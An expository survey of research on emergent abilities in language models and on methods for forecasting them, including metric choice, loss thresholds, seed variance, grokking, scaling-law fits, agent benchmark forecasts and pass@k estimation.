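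*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that the Brier score can improve even when the model has learned nothing about the questions. On a test with four options per question and the correct answers spread evenly over the four positions, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, which is much better, though it knows just as little. Schaeffer's later work found that the Brier score is only weakly linked to compute, which also undermines its role here as the smooth and predictable alternative.

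Schaeffer and colleagues had a reason for choosing edit distance that didn't depend on how the curves would look. Edit distance is nearly linear in the token error rate, so their model predicted in advance that it would remove the jump. They also argue that the original claim is itself open to the charge of selective choice. By their count, BIG-Bench offers at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes some 88,000 combinations, and a few of them are likely to show a jump by chance.

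Both sides could settle part of this dispute by naming the metric before testing the next model. Naming it early also matters for safety work, because a smooth metric found only after the jump is useless as a warning.

### When only a perfect answer counts

Wei's stronger objection is that exact match is often what people want. The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump increases gradually with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost 0% to almost 100% over a short period. She still has to clear the hurdle, even if her jumps are measured in centimetres. Many reasoning tasks are similar, because one wrong step can make all the later steps wrong.

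The danger from a model can also jump while its skill grows smoothly, because some harmful tasks fail if any part is wrong. A program for breaking into a computer may get nearly full marks for edit distance and still crash because of one wrong address. If an attacker needs 50 correct tokens and can't repair mistakes, a rise in token accuracy from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the chance of success from about 8% to about 60%.

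Schaeffer and colleagues can accept all of this. They write that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and their argument is about what causes the jump, not how important it is. They would add that a jump with smooth growth behind it is predictable. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford HAI at their university, Schaeffer says of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

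### Why smooth progress can still surprise

That conclusion goes further than the argument allows. Suppose a forecaster expects the next model to get each token right with probability 0.98, but the true figure turns out to be 0.97. For a 50-token answer, she predicts a success rate of 36% and the model achieves 22%. For a 500-token answer, the same error makes her prediction about 170 times too high. In general, overestimating $p$ by $\delta$ multiplies the predicted success rate by roughly $e^{L\delta/p}$, so longer tasks require a more accurate forecast of $p$. If she underestimates $p$ instead, her predicted success rate will be too low, which gives false reassurance about what the model can do.

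Measuring $p$ in an existing model is fairly easy. A hundred answers of 50 tokens give 5,000 observations, enough to estimate $p$ to within about half a percentage point if the errors are independent. Predicting $p$ for a model that doesn't exist yet is harder. Wei notes that researchers could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with a thousandth of the compute, while other behaviour is unpredictable even from models with half the compute. When he replied, he had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores from a smooth metric.

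A continuous measure can also seem to level off just when it matters most. Under the simple formula, the longest task a model can complete with probability $s$ has

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps, as Sinha and colleagues show. To complete 50 steps half the time, a model needs a step accuracy of about 98.6%. For 100 steps it needs 99.3%, and for 200 steps 99.65%. On a chart of step accuracy, progress would appear to be running out while the length of task the model could manage doubled and doubled again. Plotting the error rate on a logarithmic scale avoids this illusion, because the error rate halves each time.

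All of this assumes that the evaluator knows which steps to measure. Windows on Theory argues that this is doubtful, because people often can't break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until somebody has solved it. The argument also assumes that accuracy on those steps improves smoothly. Loss on general text improves smoothly, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, cites studies that found sharp transitions in continuous metrics too.

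## Jumps that continuous metrics do not remove or foresee

If a pass-fail metric caused a jump, a continuous metric should smooth it out. Some jumps remain, and they have different causes. On some tests, even continuous scores stay at chance until training reaches a certain point. Two models trained in the same way can also end up with different abilities, and a new training method can lift scores far above the curve that fitted the old one. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made the related objection in Quanta Magazine (2024) that the metric argument doesn't explain how to predict when abrupt improvement will appear, or on which metrics.

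### A threshold in pretraining loss

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They tested each model on twelve benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. Models with the same pretraining loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval's Chinese exam questions, and GSM8K in English and in Chinese), all three models performed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

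Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct choice started to rise only at the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score for spreading probability evenly over the options. Du and colleagues therefore treat the early improvement as no better than guessing.

For the mathematics problems they report only exact match, so a smoother score might have improved earlier. Du and colleagues discuss earlier work in which the perplexity of correct answers fell smoothly on almost every BIG-Bench task. They reject that measure because the perplexity of wrong answers fell too, and the two separated only at the end of training. For multiple-choice questions, evaluators therefore have to choose between log-likelihood, which improves early but isn't specific to the ability, and a measure that compares the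 options, which may not improve until the ability has begun to appear.

It is unclear why these four benchmarks share a threshold. Models may first have to learn the multiple-choice format, but this is probably not the full explanation, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start, and GSM8K has the same threshold but isn't multiple choice. Du and colleagues suspect that the four are simply harder.

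Berti and colleagues describe a case where the loss itself changes sharply. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text and measured how many of the facts a model learned. When biographies made up less than a critical share of the mix, the model memorised almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. A similar transition occurred as model size increased, and both transitions appeared in validation loss, a continuous measure. They explain this by the model's limited capacity, which training allocates to whatever reduces the overall loss most. If the same holds for a rare technical subject, a model could learn hardly any of it while a somewhat larger one learns a good deal.

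### Whether a bend is a jump

Du and colleagues propose a new definition: an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. They write performance above chance as

$$\begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $L$ is the pretraining loss, $\eta$ is the threshold and $f$ grows as the loss falls. The formula allows for a jump, if $f$ is already well above zero just past the threshold. It also allows for a bend, if $f$ starts at zero and climbs from there. Berti and colleagues call the improvement abrupt, but Du and colleagues themselves write that performance "gradually climbs", which makes it a bend.

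A bend is easier to handle than a jump because scores stay low for a while after it, so evaluators who test often enough can see the rise before the model becomes good at the task. Before the bend, though, the scores show no trend to extrapolate.

They could watch the pretraining loss instead. With a fixed amount of training data, loss falls with the number of parameters $N$ as $L(N) = L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$, where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no increase in size can remove. A model then crosses the threshold at

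$$N^* = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}.$$

This formula magnifies small errors. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, a forecaster who underestimated the gap $\eta - L_\infty$ by 5% would predict a threshold size about 1.7 times too large, so the ability would arrive before she expected.

She would also need to know $\eta$. The value of 2.2 depends on the tokenizer and the training text, so it doesn't carry over to another developer's models. Du and colleagues suggest comparing models on a shared public text, with a correction for vocabulary size. That would make thresholds comparable, but someone would still have to find them, and Du and colleagues found theirs by training models past it. Loss also doesn't always predict ability. Berti and colleagues cite Elhady and colleagues (2025), who found two models with the same perplexity that performed very differently on later tasks after the type of data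 changed.

### Identical training, different abilities

Published scaling curves usually show one training run per model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. Models of the same size were trained with the same data and settings and differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

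In one task, small models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers, with 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, one of models that could add the longer numbers and one of models that mostly failed. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could have plotted a sudden jump or a fairly straight line, depending on the seeds.

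Exact match could have produced this split, so Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a continuous error. For each test answer $x$ they computed the loss $\ell_i(x)$ on every token, given the correct tokens before it, and kept only the largest. The error is the average of these over the test set $X$:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \max_i \ell_i(x).$$

When an answer must match exactly, one wrong token makes it wrong, so the largest loss on any token is a sensible measure. It changes continuously as long as the individual losses do, but the models still fell into two clusters.

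The average over all seeds rises more smoothly than the typical result, but it may not match any model's score. If 70% of runs score 100% and the others score 0%, the average is 70%. In the addition experiment, the chance that a run succeeded mostly rose gradually with model size, and so did the average score of the successful runs. Defenders of the metric argument were therefore right to expect something smooth behind the jump, but here it is the probability that a training run succeeds, which nobody can measure by testing one model, however finely they score it.

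The split between successful and failed runs appeared suddenly. One-layer models never learned to add the longer numbers, despite perfect accuracy on the lengths they had trained on. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, well before most runs succeeded. On a separate counting task, average accuracy across all runs fell over some ranges of model size, while the average among successful runs kept rising. A larger model could therefore do worse than a smaller one by chance.

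This is a problem for developers who use small models to check what a larger one might learn. Suppose each small model has a one-in-five chance of acquiring a dangerous ability. If a developer trains five, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of them will have it, so even perfect tests would not detect it.

Zhao and colleagues found the same kind of split in language. They trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two different grammatical rules. Most of the six-layer models applied the correct rule every time, and some applied the wrong one every time.

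Training a large model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so they also tried a cheaper approximation. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomised the last attention layer and the output layer, and continued training on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, with 80 seeds per mixture. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, some runs of the smaller model scored close to 0% because they didn't produce valid answers, while others scored 25% or more. The larger model consistently scored around 25% or above. The smaller model's split also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers but not in the loss on the training text, so a developer who watched only the training loss would have had no obvious sign that the runs differed.

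The imitation is fairly loose. The models began as already trained networks with a few layers scrambled, and since guessing scores 25% on MMLU, the clusters differed mainly in whether a model could answer in the right format. Nobody has shown that large models trained from scratch split this way on difficult skills, and testing it would be very expensive.

### Grokking and hidden progress

A jump can also happen within a single training run. In 2022 Power and colleagues trained small networks on modular arithmetic and reported what they called grokking. According to Hong and Hong's *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), the networks first memorised their training examples while doing no better than chance on new ones. Much later, when the training loss was already near zero, they suddenly began to get the new examples right.

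Modular arithmetic is the arithmetic of a clock, where four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. Researchers who examined the internals of trained networks found some that represented each number as an angle and added numbers by adding angles. Zhao analyses modular arithmetic in Fourier coordinates, which describe such rotations. Once researchers knew which rotations a network used, they could measure how well it performed using only those rotations. This measure improved gradually while accuracy on new sums barely changed.

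So there was steady progress behind the jump, and a continuous measure could show it. But the researchers could define that measure only because they had already worked out how a fully trained network solved the problem. If no model has an ability yet, there is no such network to study. A measure built on clock arithmetic also can't track progress in other subjects, such as virology. Methods like this could help evaluators watch for a second model to acquire an ability, but to do so for the first, they would have to guess the solution in advance.

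Hong and Hong trained a model with 3.6 million parameters on text by Shakespeare, one character at a time. Early in training, average word length and the number of correctly spelled words changed suddenly and together, but the training and validation loss curves stayed smooth. The result comes from one very small model, and they chose the measures in order to find a transition. Still, it is a reminder that a smooth loss curve doesn't rule out sudden changes in what a model writes.

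It is uncertain how much grokking matters for large language models. In the original experiments, grokking came long after the networks had memorised a small dataset. Du and colleagues note that pretrained language models usually haven't fully fitted their data, though they may still have fitted particular patterns, such as addition. Berti and colleagues cite Abramov and colleagues (2025), who enlarged the set of facts a model trained on and thereby produced grokking on questions that require several real-world facts.

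### Jumps from new methods

A curve fitted to models built with one method can't predict how models built with the next method will score. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, are the clearest recent example. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single index on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Among models without reasoning training, the best score rose by about 6 points a year from March 2023 to February 2025. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, and since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year.

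OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024. The trend for models without reasoning training was at about 134 that month, with a 90% prediction interval extending up to about 139. At that trend's pace, frontier models would not have reached o1's score until roughly April 2026. Epoch AI included models released after o1 when fitting the trend, so a forecaster in the summer of 2024 would have had less data.

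The index is a fairly good graded measure because it draws on many tests. It rose steadily for two years and then began to rise more than twice as fast. The timing doesn't prove that reasoning training caused all of the acceleration, because developers were also changing their data and computing budgets. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3 that allow a closer comparison, each with 235 billion parameters. The ordinary version scored 139.0 and the "Thinking" version 144.8, a difference equal to almost a year of progress at the old rate. This comparison still doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the extra tokens a reasoning model uses when it answers.

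Better tools and more computation for answering can also raise scores suddenly, even after a model is released. To add reasoning training, a developer has to train a new model, which it can test before release. But anyone with access to a released model can build a better harness for it or let it work for longer. GPT-4 Turbo became better at exploiting software flaws when another team gave it a better harness. A model can therefore gain an ability after its evaluators have finished testing it, without any change in its weights or pretraining loss.

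Since September 2024, the best scores on Epoch AI's index have again followed a straight line, so forecasts may work reasonably well between changes of method. Evaluators can add a margin for future methods, but the record contains only one clear break, which gives them little basis for deciding how large to make that margin.

### Gradual change across thousands of models

Much of the evidence for sudden abilities comes from a few well-known model families. In *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*, Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024) used a much larger sample of 1,186 models with 10 million to 180 billion parameters, taken from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a flexible curve of score against model size, allowing for differences between architectures.

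They found no general pattern of flat scores followed by a sharp rise. On MMLU, scores didn't rise among the smallest fifth of the models (up to 1.3 billion parameters), but the other curves began to change immediately. Berti and colleagues report that a later analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) added 4,569 models on six harder benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve benchmarks. This result is more striking because Sun and colleagues used ordinary scores such as accuracy, which supposedly create jumps.

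The result is good evidence against a fixed size at which every model gains an ability, but much weaker evidence about any single family of models, because the leaderboard mixes models with different training data and amounts of training. If each family jumps at a different size, a curve fitted to all of them will rise gradually, just as an average over random seeds can rise gradually while individual runs either succeed or fail. Size is also a poor measure of training progress if performance follows pretraining loss regardless of size, as Du and colleagues found.

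About 63% of the 1,186 models were fine-tuned, and many of these probably share a base model. Only about 2% had between 35 and 80 billion parameters, the range where a surprise would matter most. Above roughly 7 billion parameters, the curves for several benchmarks became erratic. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the largest models scored below the smallest. Sun and colleagues conclude that abilities grow steadily up to about 7 billion parameters and are harder to predict beyond that, and they don't reject emergence. Their data date from January 2024, eight months before the first reasoning models, so the data can't show how a new method changes the curve.

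## Forecasting task success from loss and answer likelihood

Before training a large model, a developer can predict its loss fairly well from smaller models. Predicting how many questions it will answer correctly is harder. Many forecasters therefore first predict the model's loss on the correct answers, which measures how much probability it gives them, and then convert that loss into accuracy.

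### From compute to loss to accuracy

A two-step forecast starts with several small models trained with different amounts of compute. The forecaster measures each model's loss on the correct answers, which is their average negative log-likelihood, usually adjusted for length. She then fits a curve and extends it to the large model. A simple version is

$$L(C) = a - b \log_{10} C,$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and $b$ is the drop in loss for each tenfold increase. To turn loss into accuracy, she fits an S-shaped curve:

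$$\text{Acc}(L) = g + \frac{1-g}{1+e^{k(L-L_0)}}.$$

Here $g$ is the accuracy of guessing, $L_0$ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between guessing and perfect, and $k$ sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose an invented test has four options per question, so that $g$ is 0.25. Models trained with $10^{20}$, $10^{21}$ and $10^{22}$ operations have losses of 1.40, 1.20 and 1.00. Extending the line to $10^{24}$ operations gives a loss of 0.60. If $L_0$ is also 0.60 and $k$ is 15, the forecast accuracy is 62.5%.

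All three small models would score about 25%, so she could not have used their scores to find where the S-curve rises or how steeply. She needs stronger models that already answer some of the questions correctly, perhaps from an older family.

Small errors in either fit can make a large difference:

| Case | Loss at $10^{24}$ operations | Midpoint $L_0$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.60 | 0.60 | 62.5% |
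| Loss falls 10% faster than expected | 0.56 | 0.60 | 73% |
| Accuracy rises at a higher loss than expected | 0.60 | 0.64 | 73% |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.64 | 83% |

A 10% error in $b$ is only 0.02 per tenfold increase in compute, or 0.04 over two such increases. The S-curve multiplies this by up to $k(1-g)/4$, about 2.8 here, which gives an accuracy error of up to 11 percentage points. On the flat part of the curve, at a loss of 1.00, the same error would change accuracy by less than 0.2 points. The forecast is therefore least reliable for a model partway through acquiring the ability.

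### The GPT-4 and Llama 3 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early forecast of coding ability. The company predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python functions, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It skipped the loss step and extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate over a set of problems $P$:

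$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\log \text{pass rate}(C)] = \alpha C^{-k},$$

with $\alpha$ and $k$ both positive. On this scale a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, so progress shows while most attempts still fail.

OpenAI recorded its predictions before training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published chart covers the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

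The 15 missing problems matter more than the successes to anyone worried about new abilities. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so the method can only use problems that every model in the fit solves at least once in a large number of attempts. It would leave out a dangerous task that no small model ever completes. OpenAI also gives an example of a misleading trend. Accuracy on a task called Hindsight Neglect had been falling as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

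Meta used the two-step method for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and took $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the loss fit used only small models, trained with up to $10^{22}$ operations. For the accuracy fit, Meta added the older Llama 2 models, which were stronger than the small models but had different training data and a different tokenizer. On ARC Challenge, the forecast only slightly underestimated the final score.

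That is a good result for such a long extrapolation, but it covers only one set of school science questions. The forecast also relied on data from the Llama 2 models to relate loss to accuracy. Nobody could estimate that relationship for an ability that no existing model has.

### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

If the S-curve magnifies errors in the loss, a forecaster might do better without the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tried this at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as 0, called the result $Q$, and fitted

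$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

This curve is S-shaped too, but has only two numbers to estimate for each benchmark.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the direct method to models trained with up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The mean relative error was 2.0%, against 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method. On ARC Challenge, a two-step fit matched the small models more closely than one of the direct curves did but extrapolated worse. The researchers attribute this to the way errors compound. In a separate breakdown by benchmark, the direct method looks less accurate, with an average error of 4.7%, rising to 9.7% on GSM8K and 13.4% on LBPP, a coding test.

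The direct method is little use as an early warning, whereas the loss fit can at least start while accuracy is flat. Krajewski and colleagues left out every model that scored less than five points above chance because such scores were too noisy. That cutoff would have excluded all three small models in the invented example. They also found that extrapolation became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differed between tasks.

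Changing the training data can also remove the trend. Models trained only on general web text still improved on general questions, but their scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance.

### Weighting the tokens that matter

Average loss gives every token the same importance. A model can lower it by getting better at common phrases, even if it doesn't improve on the few words that decide whether a solution is right. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, gave each token in a sample of text its own weight and computed a score for each model:

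$$S = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $N$ is the number of characters and $w_i$ is the weight of token $x_i$. An S-curve then converts the score into accuracy.

A language model with an added scoring layer assigns the token weights, and an algorithm fits the S-curve to the known results of many models. Training then adjusts the scoring layer to reduce the remaining error, and these steps repeat until the predictions stop improving. Ge and colleagues used 550 examples and more than 50 open models, fitting on the smaller models in each family and testing on larger ones. The mean squared error was around 0.001, or a typical error of about three percentage points. But the procedure learns which tokens matter from differences in accuracy between models, so it can't learn the weights if every model scores zero.

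Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, instead start from solutions written by an expert, either a person or a stronger model. They feed each solution to the model being tested and record how well it predicts each token, so the model doesn't have to solve the problem itself. They combine ten statistics, such as how highly the model ranked the expert's next token, with eight ways of weighting tokens to get 80 measures.

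They tested 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming. A combination of the 80 measures, chosen using other benchmarks, ranked the models in much the same order as their real scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. Agreement with the expert on rare tokens was most often the best single measure. In a separate test on training runs, their measures predicted accuracy at 18 times the compute with roughly half the error of existing methods.

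This approach suits tasks with long solutions and no list of answers. It still needs some benchmarks with known scores to choose the combination. Also, a model that follows an expert's reasoning well may be unable to produce that reasoning alone.

### Learning the shape of the curve

All these methods assume a shape for the curve. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, instead trained a small neural network to predict the curve from examples. The network takes a model's accuracy over the first 20% of a training run and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of text, and predicts accuracy for the rest of the run.

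Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points. Ordinary S-curves were off by 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave them the true future loss, so the S-curves' error must come entirely from converting loss into accuracy. That error was about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones.

The network also did better with the token probabilities than without them or with only their average, which supports the idea that average loss omits useful information. The network predicts a range as well as a single score, and its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time.

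A developer could use such a network to monitor a training run. However, the network was trained on data from runs of models with 90 million to a billion parameters, evaluated on standard benchmarks. If none of those runs included a sudden late gain on a hard task, the network is unlikely to predict one.

### Bringing an ability forward by fine-tuning

Forecasting is hardest when every available model still performs at chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) addressed this case by fine-tuning small models, or training them further on examples of the task. After fine-tuning, accuracy began to rise at a higher pretraining loss, and so in weaker models. With more examples, it began to rise at a still higher loss.

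They describe accuracy as flat until the loss falls below a point $E$ and rising in a straight line after that. This point depends on the number of fine-tuning examples $D$:

$$E(D) = k (\log D)^{\alpha} + c.$$

The forecaster fine-tunes small models on different amounts of data, fits this curve and extends it back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. This estimates the loss at which a model will begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

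Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to saved versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the estimate was within 0.1 of the true loss, the margin they had set for success. They then removed the strongest of the small models to see how early the method would have worked. On MMLU and GSM8K, it could predict the start of improvement using models trained with about a quarter of the compute at which improvement begins, but it needed models with about half that compute on CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognize grammatical sentences.

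They also applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16%. They estimated that improvement would begin at a loss 0.15 lower than that model's, which they translated into a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. No such model existed to test this estimate. At that rate, the 0.1 margin of error in the loss could mean a model more than twice the expected size.

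Fine-tuning remains attractive for safety work because it gives a signal when prompting gives none. It may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning helps a model learn an ability faster or brings out one it already has.

### How often the forecasts fail

Published forecasts tend to feature tasks on which accuracy improves predictably. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tasks from a scaling study by Gadre and colleagues (2024). Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough to follow the simple law relating accuracy to pretraining loss. On the others, accuracy fell with scale, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or was too noisy to classify.

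The text used to measure loss could change which training collection looked better. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web pages, models trained on the RedPajama collection did better on CoQA, a question-answering test, than models with the same loss trained on the C4 collection. When they measured loss on computer code, the order reversed. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose steadily in one research group's models but went up and down in another's. One difference between the groups' tests was the number of answer options.

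Some of the other 61% of tasks may still be predictable by another method. Lourie and colleagues tested loss on general text, which is less specific than loss on the correct answers, and they counted S-shaped jumps as failures because such jumps are hard to extrapolate. Some apparent failures also come from testing models whose losses are too similar. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one such group of models but a clearer trend in a group with a wider range of losses. Still, a forecaster doesn't know in advance whether a new task will be predictable.

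Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, applied the two-step method to a task in which models predict people's choices in psychology experiments. In 85 models trained for controlled comparisons, compute explained 97% of the variation in loss on these choices. The link from loss to accuracy was much weaker. Across 35 larger open models, loss explained more than 40% of the variation in accuracy for 15 of the 24 experiments.

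A threshold of 40 per cent is low, since a fit that meets it can leave more than half the variation unexplained. Ziems and colleagues had also adjusted their prompts and tasks to make loss a better guide to accuracy, so a forecaster who used the first reasonable format might do worse. About a third of the experiments had weak fits, including one with a gambling game in which what people learned from one task could mislead them in a related one.

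Ziems and colleagues tested whether tasks with weak trends would improve only in larger models. They fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and looked at five such tasks. The larger models did significantly better on only one of the five, but showed a clear gain on both comparison tasks with strong trends. At least over that range of sizes, the flat results were therefore probably not just due to the models being too small for an ability to appear.

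### Apollo's forecasts for early 2026

Agents' success depends on long runs with tools, and evaluators usually have no single correct text whose likelihood they could measure. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, a study from Apollo Research and the training programme MATS, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) instead used a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. They then used an S-curve to convert the rating into a benchmark score.

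The forecasts for January 2026 cover three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix problems in real software, Cybench is a set of cybersecurity challenges, and RE-Bench covers machine-learning research. The low forecasts assume a simple harness, and the high ones draw on the best publicly reported results.

| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
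| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (human expert = 1) | 0.73 | No forecast |

In November 2025, two months before the forecast date, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified. This was far above the low forecast and about six points below the high one. The high forecast was therefore reasonably close, even though Pimpale and colleagues had fitted it almost entirely to models without reasoning training and warned that it might be too cautious. One good result is modest support for the method, especially as the two forecasts were 33 points apart.

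Most of that gap comes from elicitation. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Pimpale and colleagues' simple harness solved about 33% of the problems, while the best public harness solved 62.2%. The forecast score reaches 90% in March 2026 with strong elicitation and in January 2028 with the simple harness. The two forecasts are closer for Cybench, probably because few people had yet tried hard to raise the score, as they suggest. A later effort could raise it faster than the trend.

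The forecast date for agents to match the human experts on RE-Bench was around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That interval is so wide that a developer could hardly schedule safeguards around it.

### Why compute is a poor horizontal axis

Pimpale and colleagues used release dates partly because developers no longer publish the training compute of most frontier models. In their tests on 38 past models, dates also worked better than compute when Chatbot Arena ratings were the middle step. The typical error in predicting the best models' scores was then 9.5 percentage points from dates and 19.7 from compute. When they predicted scores directly, compute did slightly better, with an error of 11.9 points against 12.5 for dates.

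Inside a company, where the compute figures are known, the larger problem is that models trained with the same compute can have different abilities. Ge and colleagues trained two series of models on different mixtures of the same data sources. At equal compute, the two series differed in accuracy on HellaSwag and on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Pretraining compute also excludes later training and any extra computation used when the model answers.

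Pimpale and colleagues point out that a forecast based on the compute of one model family misses algorithmic advances in later families, and so underestimates future scores. Suppose that, in the invented example, a new method makes each training operation three times as effective. The loss at $10^{24}$ operations then falls from 0.60 to about 0.50, and accuracy rises from the forecast 62.5% to about 86%, even though neither of the original fits was wrong.

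This also makes it hard to convert a lead in compute into warning time. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, the fourfold lead that Snell's group achieved on MMLU would give about 18 months of warning, and a twofold lead about nine. If better methods are also raising abilities, the warning will be shorter.

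Developers can correct for this by training a new series of small models and refitting the curve whenever they change their methods. Forecasting from dates avoids measuring each cause of progress, but it assumes that the combined pace of progress from all the causes will stay the same. The arrival of reasoning models shows how that assumption can fail.

### Forecasts of hazardous abilities

Of the forecasts described here, only the one for Cybench concerns a plainly dangerous skill, and it uses release dates and pass-fail success rates rather than likelihood. Snell and colleagues cite deception, biological risk and malicious software as reasons to predict new abilities, but they tested their method on ordinary knowledge, mathematics, language and coding. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to record predictions for various capabilities before large training runs and hoped other developers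 would do the same.

Ziems and colleagues mention a study by Held and colleagues (2025) that measured how AI risk behaviours change with scale. These behaviours differ from the skill to carry out an attack, so a trend in one need not predict a trend in the other.

A developer could apply the two-step method with little change to multiple-choice questions about virology or chemical weapons, since these have fixed answers. Applying it to practical tasks would be harder. The approach of Patel and colleagues would need complete expert solutions, and evaluators would have to keep a correct set of instructions for a biological attack secret. Fine-tuning would need examples of the dangerous task, often several hundred, and would make the model better at that task.

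Forecasting is also harder for the company with the strongest model, which has to guess where the accuracy curve will rise because it has no stronger model to fit the curve to. A developer that is behind can fit the curve to other companies' models, some of which already succeed at the task, if it can get their loss measurements.

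## Repeated sampling and small chances of success

When a task has no single correct text whose likelihood an evaluator could measure, the evaluator can still have the model try the task many times and count how often it succeeds. This takes more compute than measuring a likelihood, but it measures success directly.

### Estimating pass@k

The chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, pass@k, is $1-(1-p)^k$ for a task with success rate $p$. For a set of tasks it is the average of these values. Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimated pass@k from $n$ runs, of which $c$ succeed:

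$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad k \le n.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs, picked from the $n$ runs, that contain only failures. If fewer than $k$ runs failed, every group contains a success, so the estimate is 1.

Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 200 runs and the evaluator wants to estimate pass@100. The fraction of 100-run subsets with no success is $(100 \times 99)/(200 \times 199)$, or about 0.25, so the estimate is 75%. The shortcut of treating the observed 1% as the true success rate gives $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%.

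If the true rate is exactly 1%, then 63% happens to be right. But a model with a true rate of 1% will sometimes succeed in none of its 200 runs and sometimes in four or five. Across all such tests, the shortcut averages 55%, while the estimator averages the correct 63%. The shortcut averages too low because pass@k rises more slowly as $p$ grows, so a lucky test raises the result by less than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

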